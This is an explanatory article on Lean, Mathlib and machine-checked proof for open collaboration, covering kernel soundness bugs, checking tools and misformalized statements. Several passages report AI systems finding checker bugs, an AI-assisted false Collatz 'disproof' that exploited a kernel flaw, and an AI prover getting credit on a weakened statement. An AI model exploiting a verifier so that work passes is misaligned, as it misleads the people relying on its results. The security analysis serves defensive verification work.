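# Machine-checked proof as a basis for mass collaboration in mathematics and AI safety theory

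## What a proof assistant is and why it matters for working with strangers

A proof assistant is a computer program for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. It checks every step of every proof. Logicians and computer scientists have built such programs since the late 1960s, but most mathematicians paid them little attention until about 2020. Since then groups of volunteers have used them to check new research, in one case within three weeks. A project that uses a proof assistant can accept a proof from anyone, because its members can find out whether the proof is correct without knowing the author or even following the argument.

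### The cost of checking a stranger's proof

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it. The reader has to fill in the steps that the author skipped, and for recent research only a specialist can do this with much confidence. Specialists are scarce, and *Beweisprüfer und KI*, an article in the German science magazine Spektrum, describes research areas where fewer than a dozen people work.

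Suppose a project that invites the public to help has five people who can check proofs. Each can check two a week, so together they can keep up with ten contributors who each send one proof a week. If a hundred more contributors join at the same rate, with no new checkers, about nine proofs in ten go unread. The project must then turn people away or accept unchecked proofs, and an error in one lemma (a smaller result used to prove a theorem) undermines every later result that uses it.

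The shortage can affect famous authors too. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, had a proof in a field so new that, according to Spektrum, nobody else knew it well enough to vouch for the argument. He asked users of a proof assistant called Lean to check it, and after about half a year they told him it was right.

A far larger case came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had developed the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and its 17 million lines of Lean code were too many for any panel of referees to read. One day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code on their own machines, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland (2026),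 in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged 175,187 separate files without an error, and one independently written program checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. But the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the argument, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

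### Writing a proof for a machine

Formalization is the work of writing a definition, a statement or a proof in a language that a proof assistant can check. A proof in a journal leaves a good deal to its reader. The author writes "clearly", uses one symbol in two senses, or skips a case that resembles the previous one. In a formal language every object needs a definition, and every step needs a rule or an earlier result to justify it. Here is a small theorem in Lean with its proof:

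```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b m n : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement. It is that, for any four natural numbers *a*, *b*, *m* and *n*, if *a* is twice *m* and *b* is twice *n*, then *a* + *b* is twice the sum of *m* and *n*. In ordinary words, the sum of two even numbers is even. The labels `ha` and `hb` name the two assumptions so that the proof can refer to them.

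The last line is the proof. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", is a tactic, an instruction that carries out one or more proof steps so the author doesn't have to write them in full. Here it replaces *a* with 2*m*, then *b* with 2*n*, and then multiplies out the bracket on the right using `Nat.mul_add`, a fact that someone else proved earlier. Both sides of the equation are now 2*m* + 2*n*, so the proof is finished. If the author had claimed that the sum was 2(*m* + *n*) + 1, the same tactic would have left two different expressions, and Lean would have reported an error. Lean checks the proof as the author types. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes it as responding to each line by accepting the step or flagging a mistake.

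An author who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place. Lean issues a warning but lets other people use the theorem as if it were proved. One person can state a lemma, a second can try to prove it, and a third can meanwhile build on it. Searching for `sorry` finds the proofs that are still missing.

As the tactics run, Lean builds a complete proof in the computer's memory. The proof resembles a very long calculation in which each line names the rule or earlier theorem that justifies it. Checking it takes no insight. A small part of Lean, the kernel, confirms that each line follows. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in his slides *Lean*, "You only need to trust the small kernel." The outcome does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it.

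Proof assistants differ from the mathematical software that newcomers sometimes confuse them with. LaTeX typesets papers but does not check whether their claims are true, and programs such as Mathematica compute answers without building proofs. Rothgang (2026) draws both distinctions in *Introduction to Mathlib* and adds that Lean is not an AI system either, although people can build AI systems on top of it.

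Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum that a one-page textbook proof takes several days or weeks to formalize, even when the library already contains all the concepts it needs. The length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one is called the "de Bruijn factor", and it is about four for a typical article in Mizar, an older proof assistant. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that the factor is very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why formalizers have done so little there. Large formalizations have therefore usually needed many people, who can be strangers because a machine checks their proofs.

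### Lean and Mathlib

De Moura began Lean in 2013, while at Microsoft Research. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that for several years he and Sebastian Ullrich were the only people adding code to it. In July 2023 the two founded a nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which now develops the system. Lean FRO's *About* lists several charitable foundations among its funders.

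Lean itself contains very little mathematics. Its users rely mostly on Mathlib, a free library of definitions and theorems that volunteers began in 2017. The Lean community's year-end review, *2021*, lists 72,847 theorems by 209 contributors at the end of that year. By August 2026, according to Rothgang, the library had 285,000 theorems, about 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors, though software generates many of the entries automatically. De Moura's slides give its length as more than 2.2 million lines, but about a third of the lines were comments or blank in a count that a user posted in November 2025, preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025). Alpöge's proof is nearly eight times as long as the whole library, including comments and blank lines.

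Mathlib's unity matters more to a collaboration than its size. Its maintainers, the people with authority to accept changes, keep it as a single library whose parts are all compatible with each other. Someone who needs a fact about groups and another about curved surfaces can use them together without translating between two authors' conventions. A new project can also start from definitions that experts have examined. The Riemann proof benefited from this because the hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, so nobody had to argue over Alpöge's wording of it.

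### From Automath to thirty volunteers

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began Automath, which many regard as the first proof checker, in 1967. Ten years later L. S. van Benthem Jutting used it to formalize an entire textbook, Edmund Landau's *Foundations of Analysis*. In Poland, Andrzej Trybulec started Mizar in 1973 with a language close enough to ordinary mathematical prose that most mathematicians could read it. Mizar's shared library had contributions from 241 authors by 2012. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) puts that library at 3.7 million lines and calls it the oldest and perhaps the largest of its kind.

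In 1994 a group of researchers published the QED manifesto, choosing to remain anonymous. It proposed a single computer database of all mathematical knowledge, with every proof checked by machine. The group held conferences in 1994 and 1995 and seems to have dissolved by 1996, having produced only plans. In 2007 Freek Wiedijk, who tracks which famous theorems have been formalized in each proof assistant, argued that the project failed mainly because very few people worked on formalization, since fully mechanized mathematics had no compelling application. He also thought that formal mathematics still didn't look enough like ordinary mathematics.

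In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Johannes Kepler's 1611 conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not be more certain. Hales responded with Flyspeck, a project to formalize the entire proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. Baanen and colleagues cite Flyspeck as an example of combining large libraries from two different proof assistants.

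For comparison, an AI system helped complete the formalization of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions in 2026. AIhub's *Maryna Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) reports that finishing dimension 8 took five days and dimension 24 took two weeks, which came to more than 200,000 lines. The comparison with Flyspeck makes the newer tools look slightly better than they are, because Viazovska's proofs need far less computation than Hales's did.

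Hales also helped bring the proof assistant Lean to mathematicians' attention. In 2017 he gave a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge about a database of precisely stated theorems, and when someone asked which system he would use, he answered Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, was in the audience and later became one of Lean's best-known advocates among mathematicians. He told the story in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022).

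Scholze's 2020 request became the Liquid Tensor Experiment, whose volunteers had formalized the whole theorem by 2022. In November 2023 Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a statement about sets of numbers whose sums overlap heavily. Tao then organized its formalization like a Polymath project, an open online collaboration among mathematicians. About thirty people took part. Watkins (2025), in *Proof assistants (part 2)*, notes that some were computer scientists and some simply enjoyed puzzles. They finished in about three weeks, before the four mathematicians submitted their paper to a journal.

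Twenty-eight people worked on Carleson's theorem, a harder theorem about Fourier series, from 2024 to 2025. According to Rothgang, many of them were undergraduates or had no background in the subject. The Equational Theories Project, which began in September 2024, similarly opened many small new questions to volunteers.

Wiedijk's 2007 diagnosis is out of date. Researchers now have a reason to formalize proofs because they want to know whether a new one is right before anyone builds on it. AI systems have made this more pressing by producing proofs faster than anyone can read them.

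### How strangers edit the same files

Thirty people writing into one set of files need a way to coordinate, and formalization projects borrow theirs from software development. They keep the files in a repository, which is a shared folder with a record of every change. Contributors normally edit a copy rather than the shared version, then submit their changes as a proposal, which programmers call a pull request. Others can read the proposal, comment on it and ask for revisions. If they are satisfied, they merge it into the shared version.

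Continuous integration automatically runs a set of scripts on every pull request. In ordinary software these scripts run tests, which can miss faults, whereas in a Lean repository they compile the files, which includes checking every proof. Mathlib's scripts also look for added axioms (assumptions that nobody has to prove) and for attempts to tamper with Lean's internal records. Baanen and colleagues stress that beginners can propose changes without fear of breaking other people's proofs, because if the code compiles, the proofs are still valid.

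Mathlib still requires a maintainer to approve each change. A correct proof can rest on an awkward definition that causes trouble for everyone who uses it later, and only an experienced person will notice. Experienced reviewers' attention is as scarce as the refereeing it partly replaces. Between 2019 and August 2026, the number of contributors grew tenfold from 73, while the number of maintainers grew from 11 to 28. Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 open pull requests in 2025. Checking proofs used to limit how many strangers a project could admit. The proof assistant now does that checking, and a library like Mathlib is limited instead by the need for human judgement of definitions and design.

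Mizar had a checker, a shared library and, from 2006, compulsory review, but the quick campaigns around a single new theorem came with Lean. A checker alone therefore doesn't explain why mass participation worked, and the history leaves the other causes unclear.

The answer matters outside mathematics because some AI safety researchers also want theorems. Some work on guaranteed-safe AI. They hope to describe formally a system's surroundings and what it must not do, then prove that it will stay within those limits. Others work on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Do these agendas have the features that let thirty strangers finish a proof in three weeks?

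## What the checker guarantees and what people must still check

When Lean accepts a theorem, it guarantees that the formal statement has a formal proof from known assumptions. That guarantee can fail if the software has a bug, and in the summer of 2026 Lean's developers fixed several bugs that had allowed it to accept false proofs. Even a valid proof can be useless if the statement doesn't mean what its author intended. Mistaken statements are far more common than bugs in the checker, and people have to find most of them by reading.

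### From a text file to an accepted theorem

Suppose a volunteer submits `even_add_even`, the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, to a project. A part of Lean called the elaborator reads the submission as plain text and fills in whatever the author left implicit. The sign `+`, for example, can mean addition of natural numbers, real numbers or matrices, and the elaborator determines the meaning from the types of *a* and *b*. It also runs the tactics and records their steps in the complete formal proof, called a proof term.

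Lean then passes the statement and the proof term to the kernel, which handles only a very simple language, without tactics or shorthand. If the kernel accepts the proof, Lean adds the theorem to the environment, its record of the definitions, theorems and axioms accepted so far. Lean saves this record to disk so later files can import the theorem without proving it again.

*Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that a faulty tactic does little harm, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof the tactic builds. Contributors can therefore use any tactic, including ones they wrote themselves.

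The kernel cannot check whether the elaborator interpreted a statement as intended, because it receives only the elaborator's output. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's open collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, gives a small example. Suppose a project asks volunteers to fill in the value of `1 / 2 * 2`. The answer is 1 in the rational numbers but 0 in the natural numbers, where division rounds down and 1 / 2 is 0. By default, Lean chooses the type of number only after processing both sides of the equation, so a volunteer's answer can change the meaning of the question.

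A contributor who wants to cheat can also bypass the kernel. Lean files can contain programs as well as proofs, and Lean runs those programs while it builds the project. *AXLE* (2026), which presents a set of online tools for Lean, describes a test case in which a program turns off kernel checking and writes `False` directly into the environment as a theorem. `False` is a proposition that should have no proof, and anyone who has a proof of it can prove any other statement.

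### Missing proofs, compiled code and unchecked theorems

How carefully a project should check a submission depends on who sent it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to deceive the user or exploit a bug. It groups AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed with the malicious ones. An AI system that tries thousands of ways to satisfy the checker may find a bug before it finds a proof. A project open to strangers should treat every submission as if it were malicious.

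The editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted it, even if the theorem uses an earlier result whose proof is still `sorry`. To find such gaps, a reviewer can run `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. Ordinary theorems need at most three, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are all standard parts of Lean's logic. A missing proof appears in the list as `sorryAx`, and any extra axiom a contributor added appears under its own name.

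The command can miss axioms that a theorem reaches through certain imported types, according to *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), a paper on proofs about programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. The project's team wrote their own script to trace the axioms from scratch.

Some proofs consist mostly of calculation, and the kernel calculates slowly. The tactic `native_decide` gives the calculation to a compiled program, and the kernel accepts the answer without checking it. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026), a proof about the fewest multiplications needed to multiply two small matrices, used compiled programs that ran between a hundred and a thousand times faster than the kernel. But the proof then depends on Lean's compiler, a C compiler, and an arithmetic library, any of which could have a bug.

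Lean does not check that the compiled program matches the definition in the theorem, and the same paper shows how easily this can go wrong. The researchers used a toy program compiled from an older version of its definition to obtain a proof of `False` that Lean accepted. They have since published a second proof of the matrix result in which the kernel does every calculation. Mathlib bans `native_decide`, as Kim Morrison noted in a Zulip Chat Archive discussion. The ban is easy to enforce because every use of the tactic adds an entry to the list of axioms.

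The tool lean4checker guards against theorems that someone added to the environment without a check. It reads the saved files and has the kernel recheck every definition and proof from a clean start. The unchecked `False` from the AXLE example fails this recheck. Because lean4checker uses the official kernel, it repeats any mistake the kernel makes. It also assumes that the saved files have a valid format, and a determined attacker could exploit that assumption.

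### Second kernels and trusted statements

A reviewer who doubts the kernel can check the proof with a different one. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, an independent kernel, in Rust. Another kernel, lean4lean, is written almost entirely in Lean, and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) reports what was believed to be the first use of it by any project. The lean4lean kernel offers less protection than nanoda. Lean's Kernel Arena, a website that runs many checkers on the same tests, describes lean4lean as derived from the official kernel and likely to share some of its bugs.

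Nanoda has had bugs too. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* gives the natural numbers a false rule for reasoning from one number to the next, and nanoda accepted the resulting proof of `False` until its developers fixed it. The official kernel is also less simple than people often suggest. It uses a fast arithmetic library so that it doesn't have to count up from zero. In a May 2025 message in the Zulip Chat Archive, Mario Carneiro, the developer of lean4lean, complained that the list of such shortcuts kept growing and said they had already caused two soundness bugs, which allow a proof of something false.

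A second kernel doesn't help if the contributor has proved the wrong theorem. Someone might weaken the statement slightly and keep its name, or redefine a symbol so that the same text means something different. In the same month, according to the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute listed what he wanted from a tool that would trace axioms and compare theorem statements correctly even if the user's code contained tricks. Lean FRO's comparator now does much of this. A maintainer writes the intended statement in a trusted file called the challenge. Comparator builds the submission inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where hostile code can do no damage, and exports the finished proof. Outside the sandbox, it then checks that the proved statement matches the challenge and runs the proof through the official kernel, nanoda, or both.

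Lean's manual calls this the gold standard and lists what a user must still trust: that the sandbox is secure, that comparator works, that the kernels don't all fail on the same proof, and that the challenge and Lean's logic are correct.

How much we must assume about Lean's logic depends on the theorem. Some theorems claim that no number has a certain property, where a computer could recognize an exception if given one. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) notes that trusting a proof of such a theorem only requires the logic to be consistent. If an exception existed, a finite calculation would prove it, so Lean could prove both the theorem and its negation. Other theorems need the stronger assumption that everything the logic proves is true.

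### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry` and passed both the official kernel and a copy of nanoda, but it was false.

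The developers' account, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the error to how the kernel handled certain definitions. A Lean user can define a new type by listing the ways to build its objects. The definition can use another type, which may take parameters. To process such a definition, the kernel constructs an auxiliary type. If a parameter had no effect on how the objects were built, the kernel left it out of the auxiliary type and never checked what the user had supplied for it. Someone could put an ill-formed expression there and use it to derive `False`.

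Ordinary Lean text could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks those parameters. The proof had to include a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's work to a small proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026).

Whether an independent kernel caught the bug depended on the kernel and its version. Nanoda did check the parameter that the official kernel skipped, but the copy that passed Kumar's proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug that happened to let it accept the hidden expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and the current version no longer had it. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because it had copied that part of the official kernel's design. Comparator protected users only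 if they also ran an up-to-date nanoda.

In November, the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argued that checking with several kernels works because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. That is a good argument about accidental errors, but it is weaker against a person or an AI system that knows the kernels, since a single proof can exploit a different bug in each. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that his AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

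Other bugs were found around the same time. Patrick Hulin had found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a program in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists five definite soundness problems, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz proof. Two of the five could get an invalid proof past comparator when nobody ran another kernel alongside it. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, version 4.34.0 then fixed three more that OpenAI had reported after using AI to attack the software.

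The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle. An honest volunteer is very unlikely to hit one by accident. Worryingly, AI models now make these bugs much easier to find, and open projects increasingly receive proofs written by AI models.

### A short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes 13 million lines in Anthropic's machine formalization. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the proof exploits a bug in a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a text. If a user asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition correctly gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole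 original. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the piece was empty, and `native_decide` proved that it wasn't. The company could then use this contradiction to prove Fermat's theorem or anything else.

The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the unsafe use of memory about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining disagreement within five days. Version 4.34.0-rc1, a test release, includes the repair.

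The kernel was not at fault, and independent kernels could not have found the mistake by redoing the calculation, because they have no access to Lean's compiler. The blue ticks in the editor gave no warning, but the list of axioms did expose the mistake. For this proof, `#print axioms` shows the three standard axioms and a fourth that comes from `native_decide`, so a project that bans the tactic would have rejected the proof.

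### A true theorem with the wrong meaning

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that nobody can overdraw a bank account, and writes this:

```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the proof, and none of the tools described above would flag a problem. But the theorem does not limit withdrawals, so a customer with 2 euros could take out 3. `Nat` means the natural numbers, which have no negatives, and Lean defines 2 - 3 as 0. The theorem is true only because every natural number is at least 0.

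If the programmer changes `Nat` to `Int`, the integers, 2 - 3 becomes -1 and the statement is false. Any attempt to prove it will fail, and the programmer will soon see that the theorem must also assume that the withdrawal is no larger than the balance.

Division causes similar trouble. In Lean a function has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0. This convention saves users from proving that a divisor isn't zero every time they write a fraction, and theorems that need a nonzero divisor include that as an assumption. But Lean will also accept a proof that some real number has a reciprocal of 0, because under this convention 0 does. A mathematician who didn't know the convention would call that statement false.

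Software can find some of these mistakes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of the problem sets that researchers use to test AI provers, describes twelve automatic checks. One check flags any statement that subtracts *b* from *a* in the natural numbers, unless it can prove that *b* is no larger than *a*. Another tries to derive `False` from the theorem's assumptions. If it succeeds, the theorem is true only because nothing can satisfy those assumptions.

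A flag is a reason for a person to look, since the author may have intended the odd behaviour. Sometimes a quick look is enough. In July 2025 a stranger's claimed proof of the Collatz conjecture reached the Lean forum, and Aaron Liu noticed that the statement did not exclude zero, according to the Zulip Chat Archive. Half of zero is zero, so starting from zero the procedure never reaches 1. The statement was false as written, so Liu could dismiss the proof without reading it.

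### How often statements go wrong

The best figures come from Formal Conjectures, which collects open problems and known theorems from many sources, especially the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations, which are formal statements that fail to capture the intended mathematics. They group the errors as follows.

| Kind of error | Cases fixed | Example |
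|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the source | 140 | Erdős Problem 944 asks whether certain graphs exist, but the formal version fixed their vertices in advance |
| Misunderstanding a Lean definition | 103 | A definition of "all coefficients are odd" that no polynomial could satisfy |
| Missing an unwritten convention | 23 | A problem of Ben Green's concerns only sufficiently large numbers, but its text doesn't mention this |
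| Copying an error in the literature | 15 | Erdős left "at most" out of a condition in Problem 918 when he restated it in 1969 |
| Misreading Lean's syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket in Erdős Problem 1054 changed what the limit applied to |
| Following a source that was itself wrong | 1 | Erdős Problem 728 |

The polynomial example shows how harmless these errors can look. Lean treats a polynomial as having a coefficient for every power of *x*, with coefficients above the polynomial's highest power set to 0, which is even. A definition that requires every coefficient to be odd therefore excludes every polynomial, and any theorem about "all polynomials with odd coefficients" becomes trivially true. The contributors fixed the definition by applying the requirement only to coefficients up to the highest power.

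Nobody knows how many errors remain after the 291 corrections, so the corrections alone don't give an error rate. To estimate one, the DeepMind group and its collaborators audited 100 statements from an early release and found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven differed slightly from the source but were at least as hard to prove, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended, so a prover could get credit for proving too little. Half of the 100 were textbook results, basic library facts or simple tests. These are usually easier to state than research problems, so the rate for research problems alone could well be higher.

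Volunteers may lose weeks on a statement that has no proof, but they won't publish a false result. A weakened statement can mislead them into thinking they have solved the intended problem. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes an AI model's attempts at 100 conjectures. Two of the model's solutions settled only a weaker statement that the researchers had written by mistake, and the researchers counted both as failures.

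The risk of misformalization also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tested AI models on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, considered the risk fairly low because its statements involve little beyond integers and elementary operations. Statements in other fields can rest on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any one definition changes what the statement means.

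Formal Conjectures relies first on human reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. It also asks people who introduce a definition to prove simple facts about it. These tests and basic facts make up more than a third of the collection. A test that *x* + 1 has odd coefficients would have exposed the bad polynomial definition. The group also regularly runs AlphaProof, DeepMind's automatic prover, to look for proofs and disproofs of the statements. People who inspect the results mostly find misformalizations, so an unexpectedly easy proof of a hard conjecture is a good reason to reread the statement.

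Some corrections have improved the mathematics itself. Erdős Problem 978 asked whether a certain polynomial takes infinitely many values of a special kind. Several people tried to formalize the problem and found that it needed conditions Erdős had not written down, so the original wording changed.

### What people still have to read

Projects also depend on programs that Lean's kernel does not check, such as those that combine results, count them or publish them on a website. In the Equational Theories Project, volunteers proved some implications between algebraic laws in Lean and used a separate program to derive the rest by chaining: if law A implies law B, and B implies C, then A implies C. The reasoning is elementary, but the program could still have a bug or miss a case. A participant acknowledged in May 2025 that the project had to trust this calculation, according to the Zulip Chat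 Archive. Participants had discussed proving a final theorem in Lean to cover the whole result, but had not done so. Without such a theorem, someone has to review the program as carefully as any other important software.

In Lean, people have to read the final statement and every definition it uses, then the definitions those use, until they reach ones that others have already examined. This can be quick even when the proof is very long. For the Riemann Hypothesis claim, reviewers could check that the code stated the right hypothesis, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports, without reading the rest of the code.

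People don't need to read the intermediate lemmas to know that the final theorem is correct. Suppose the theorem depends on 500 lemmas from strangers, and one stranger has misstated a lemma but proved it as written. If the theorem's proof still works with that lemma, the theorem is valid. Otherwise, the checker rejects the proof, and somebody has to write a better lemma. A careless contributor can waste other people's time but cannot make the final theorem false, provided that the kernel works and someone trustworthy has checked the final statement and its definitions.

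## How a known proof is split into pieces that strangers can take

A proof assistant can check each lemma separately, so different people can prove the lemmas of one theorem at the same time and in any order. But somebody who understands the whole argument must first split it into lemmas and state each one in Lean. Most projects do this with a blueprint, a plan of the proof in ordinary mathematical prose that links every definition and lemma to its Lean code. The volunteers who formalized the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (PFR) in November 2023 planned their work on a public forum, so we can follow the method almost hour by hour.

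### Why a statement is enough

Suppose one contributor needs the fact that a certain quantity is never negative, and a second offers to prove it. If the proof were in a journal article, the first would probably have to read it to be sure of using the result correctly, because authors often mention an assumption only once, many pages earlier, or leave it to the reader. The statement of a Lean theorem includes all its assumptions. Once the two contributors agree on that statement, it serves as what programmers call an interface. The first can use the lemma with `sorry` in place of its proof, and the second can prove it without knowing what it is for. The first contributor's file doesn't need to change when the proof is added.

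In a social media post halfway through the project, Tao (2023) called this effect "decoupling". People who knew the mathematics could plan the proof with little knowledge of Lean, while Lean experts could improve the code without understanding the proof. Volunteers could even prove a theorem before the lemmas it relies on. Sébastien Gouëzel did this with PFR itself. On 27 November he finished the last step, which derives the conjecture from a version about random variables. According to Tao's thread *Outstanding tasks, version 4.0* (2023), other volunteers were still proving results that this step depended on.

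### From a paper to a list of open tasks

The organizer starts with definitions. The PFR proof relies on the entropy *H*[*X*] of a random variable *X*, which measures how unpredictable its value is. In *PFR Blueprint* (2024), Tao uses entropy to define the Ruzsa distance between two random variables *X* and *Y* whose values can be added and subtracted:

$$d[X;Y] = H[X'-Y'] - \tfrac{1}{2}H[X'] - \tfrac{1}{2}H[Y']$$

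Here *X*′ and *Y*′ are independent copies of *X* and *Y*. If *X* and *Y* are fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 counts as 0, then *X*′ − *Y*′ is also a fair coin flip. All three entropies are therefore one bit, and the distance is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0.

The lemmas come next, with `sorry` in place of their proofs. One lemma in the blueprint is that |*H*[*X*] − *H*[*Y*]| is at most 2*d*[*X*; *Y*]. Another is that *d*[*X*; *Y*] is never negative, which follows from the first in one line because an absolute value is never negative.

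The organizer also records which other entries each entry uses. Software written by Patrick Massot turns these records into a dependency graph. Watkins explains that rectangles are definitions, ellipses are lemmas and theorems, and an arrow runs from each entry to the entries that use it. Each shape turns green when volunteers finish its entry.

The graph has to separate what a statement needs from what its proof needs. Stating in Lean that the Ruzsa distance is never negative requires only the definition of the distance. The proof also needs the lemma about |*H*[*X*] − *H*[*Y*]|, but a volunteer can use that lemma before anyone has proved it. A volunteer can therefore start a task as soon as the definitions in its statement are in Lean.

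Volunteers then fill in the proofs, and anyone who gets stuck can divide a task further. For example, Kyle Miller reduced one of the PFR bounds to an identity he couldn't yet prove and left the identity for someone else. Mantas Baksys later proved it.

Dillies and Tao differed on how small the pieces of the PFR proof should be. Tao had given nearly every lemma its own entry in the blueprint, whereas Dillies, who set the blueprint up, thought that easy lemmas didn't each need one. The slides of *The Equational Theories Project* recommend many small lemmas over a few large ones and advise organizers to spell out details that a paper would call obvious. The last fact that PFR needed was a detail of this kind, that the sets {1}, {2} and {3, 4} have no elements in common. Such details can take more work than the deep parts of a proof.

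### One node, from request to proof

On 27 November Massot asked whether any lemma was still unclaimed. Other volunteers had claimed all the main tasks, so Tao suggested a new one and added it to the blueprint. The discussion is in *Outstanding tasks, version 4.0*.

PFR concerns groups in which the order of addition doesn't matter and every element added to itself gives zero. Strings of bits are an example, if you add them place by place without carrying. Let *A* be a finite set of such strings, and suppose all the possible sums of two strings from *A* include at most *K* times as many different strings as *A* does. Then there is a subgroup *H* (a smaller group inside the first), no larger than *A*, such that fewer than 2*K*¹² shifted copies of *H* cover *A*. If *K* is 1, a single copy covers *A*, so *A* is a shifted copy of *H*.

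The project's main theorem also assumed that the whole group was finite. Massot's task was to remove that assumption. In Lean, the new theorem looks like this, with some names changed and some parts in a different order:

```lean
theorem PFR_conjecture' {G : Type*} [AddCommGroup G] [ElementaryAddCommGroup G 2]
    (K : ℝ) (A : Set G) (A_finite : A.Finite) (A_nonempty : A.Nonempty)
    (few_sums : Nat.card (A + A) ≤ K * Nat.card A) :
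    ∃ (shifts : Set G) (H : AddSubgroup G),
      A ⊆ shifts + H ∧ Nat.card shifts < 2 * K ^ 12 ∧ shifts.Finite ∧
      Nat.card H ≤ Nat.card A ∧ (H : Set G).Finite
```

The first line describes the group *G*. The next two require *A* to be finite, have at least one element, and produce few sums. The conclusion follows the sign ∃, which means "there exist".

This theorem depends on one other result, the version for finite groups. Because adding an element twice has no effect, *n* elements can generate at most 2ⁿ different sums. The set *A* therefore lies inside a finite subgroup, where the finite version applies. This argument doesn't involve entropy. Massot finished it on 28 November, 19 hours after agreeing to do it. Nearly two hours later, the dependency graph still showed two unfinished entries.

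The Lean statement of the theorem that Tao uploaded was wrong. The function `Nat.card` counts the elements of a set but returns 0 if the set is infinite. Tao intended his bound on the number of sums to imply that *A* was finite, but every infinite set also satisfied it, because 0 is at most *K* times 0. Massot noticed the error nine minutes after Tao announced the statement. The version above includes the missing assumption, `A_finite`. Dustin Mixon found a separate error in the prose version, which described *A* as a subset of itself instead of a subset of *G*.

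### Three weeks in November 2023

Tao and his thirty or so volunteers worked from a paper that, Watkins notes, was 33 pages long and mostly self-contained, so they didn't have to formalize much earlier research first.

Tao announced in *Blueprint is starting!* (15 November 2023) that Dillies had set up an empty blueprint. He then spent most of his time copying the paper's argument into it and adding statements to the Lean files. Massot told him this was the best way to encourage volunteers. He warned that some of the statements would inevitably be slightly wrong, but people could fix them later.

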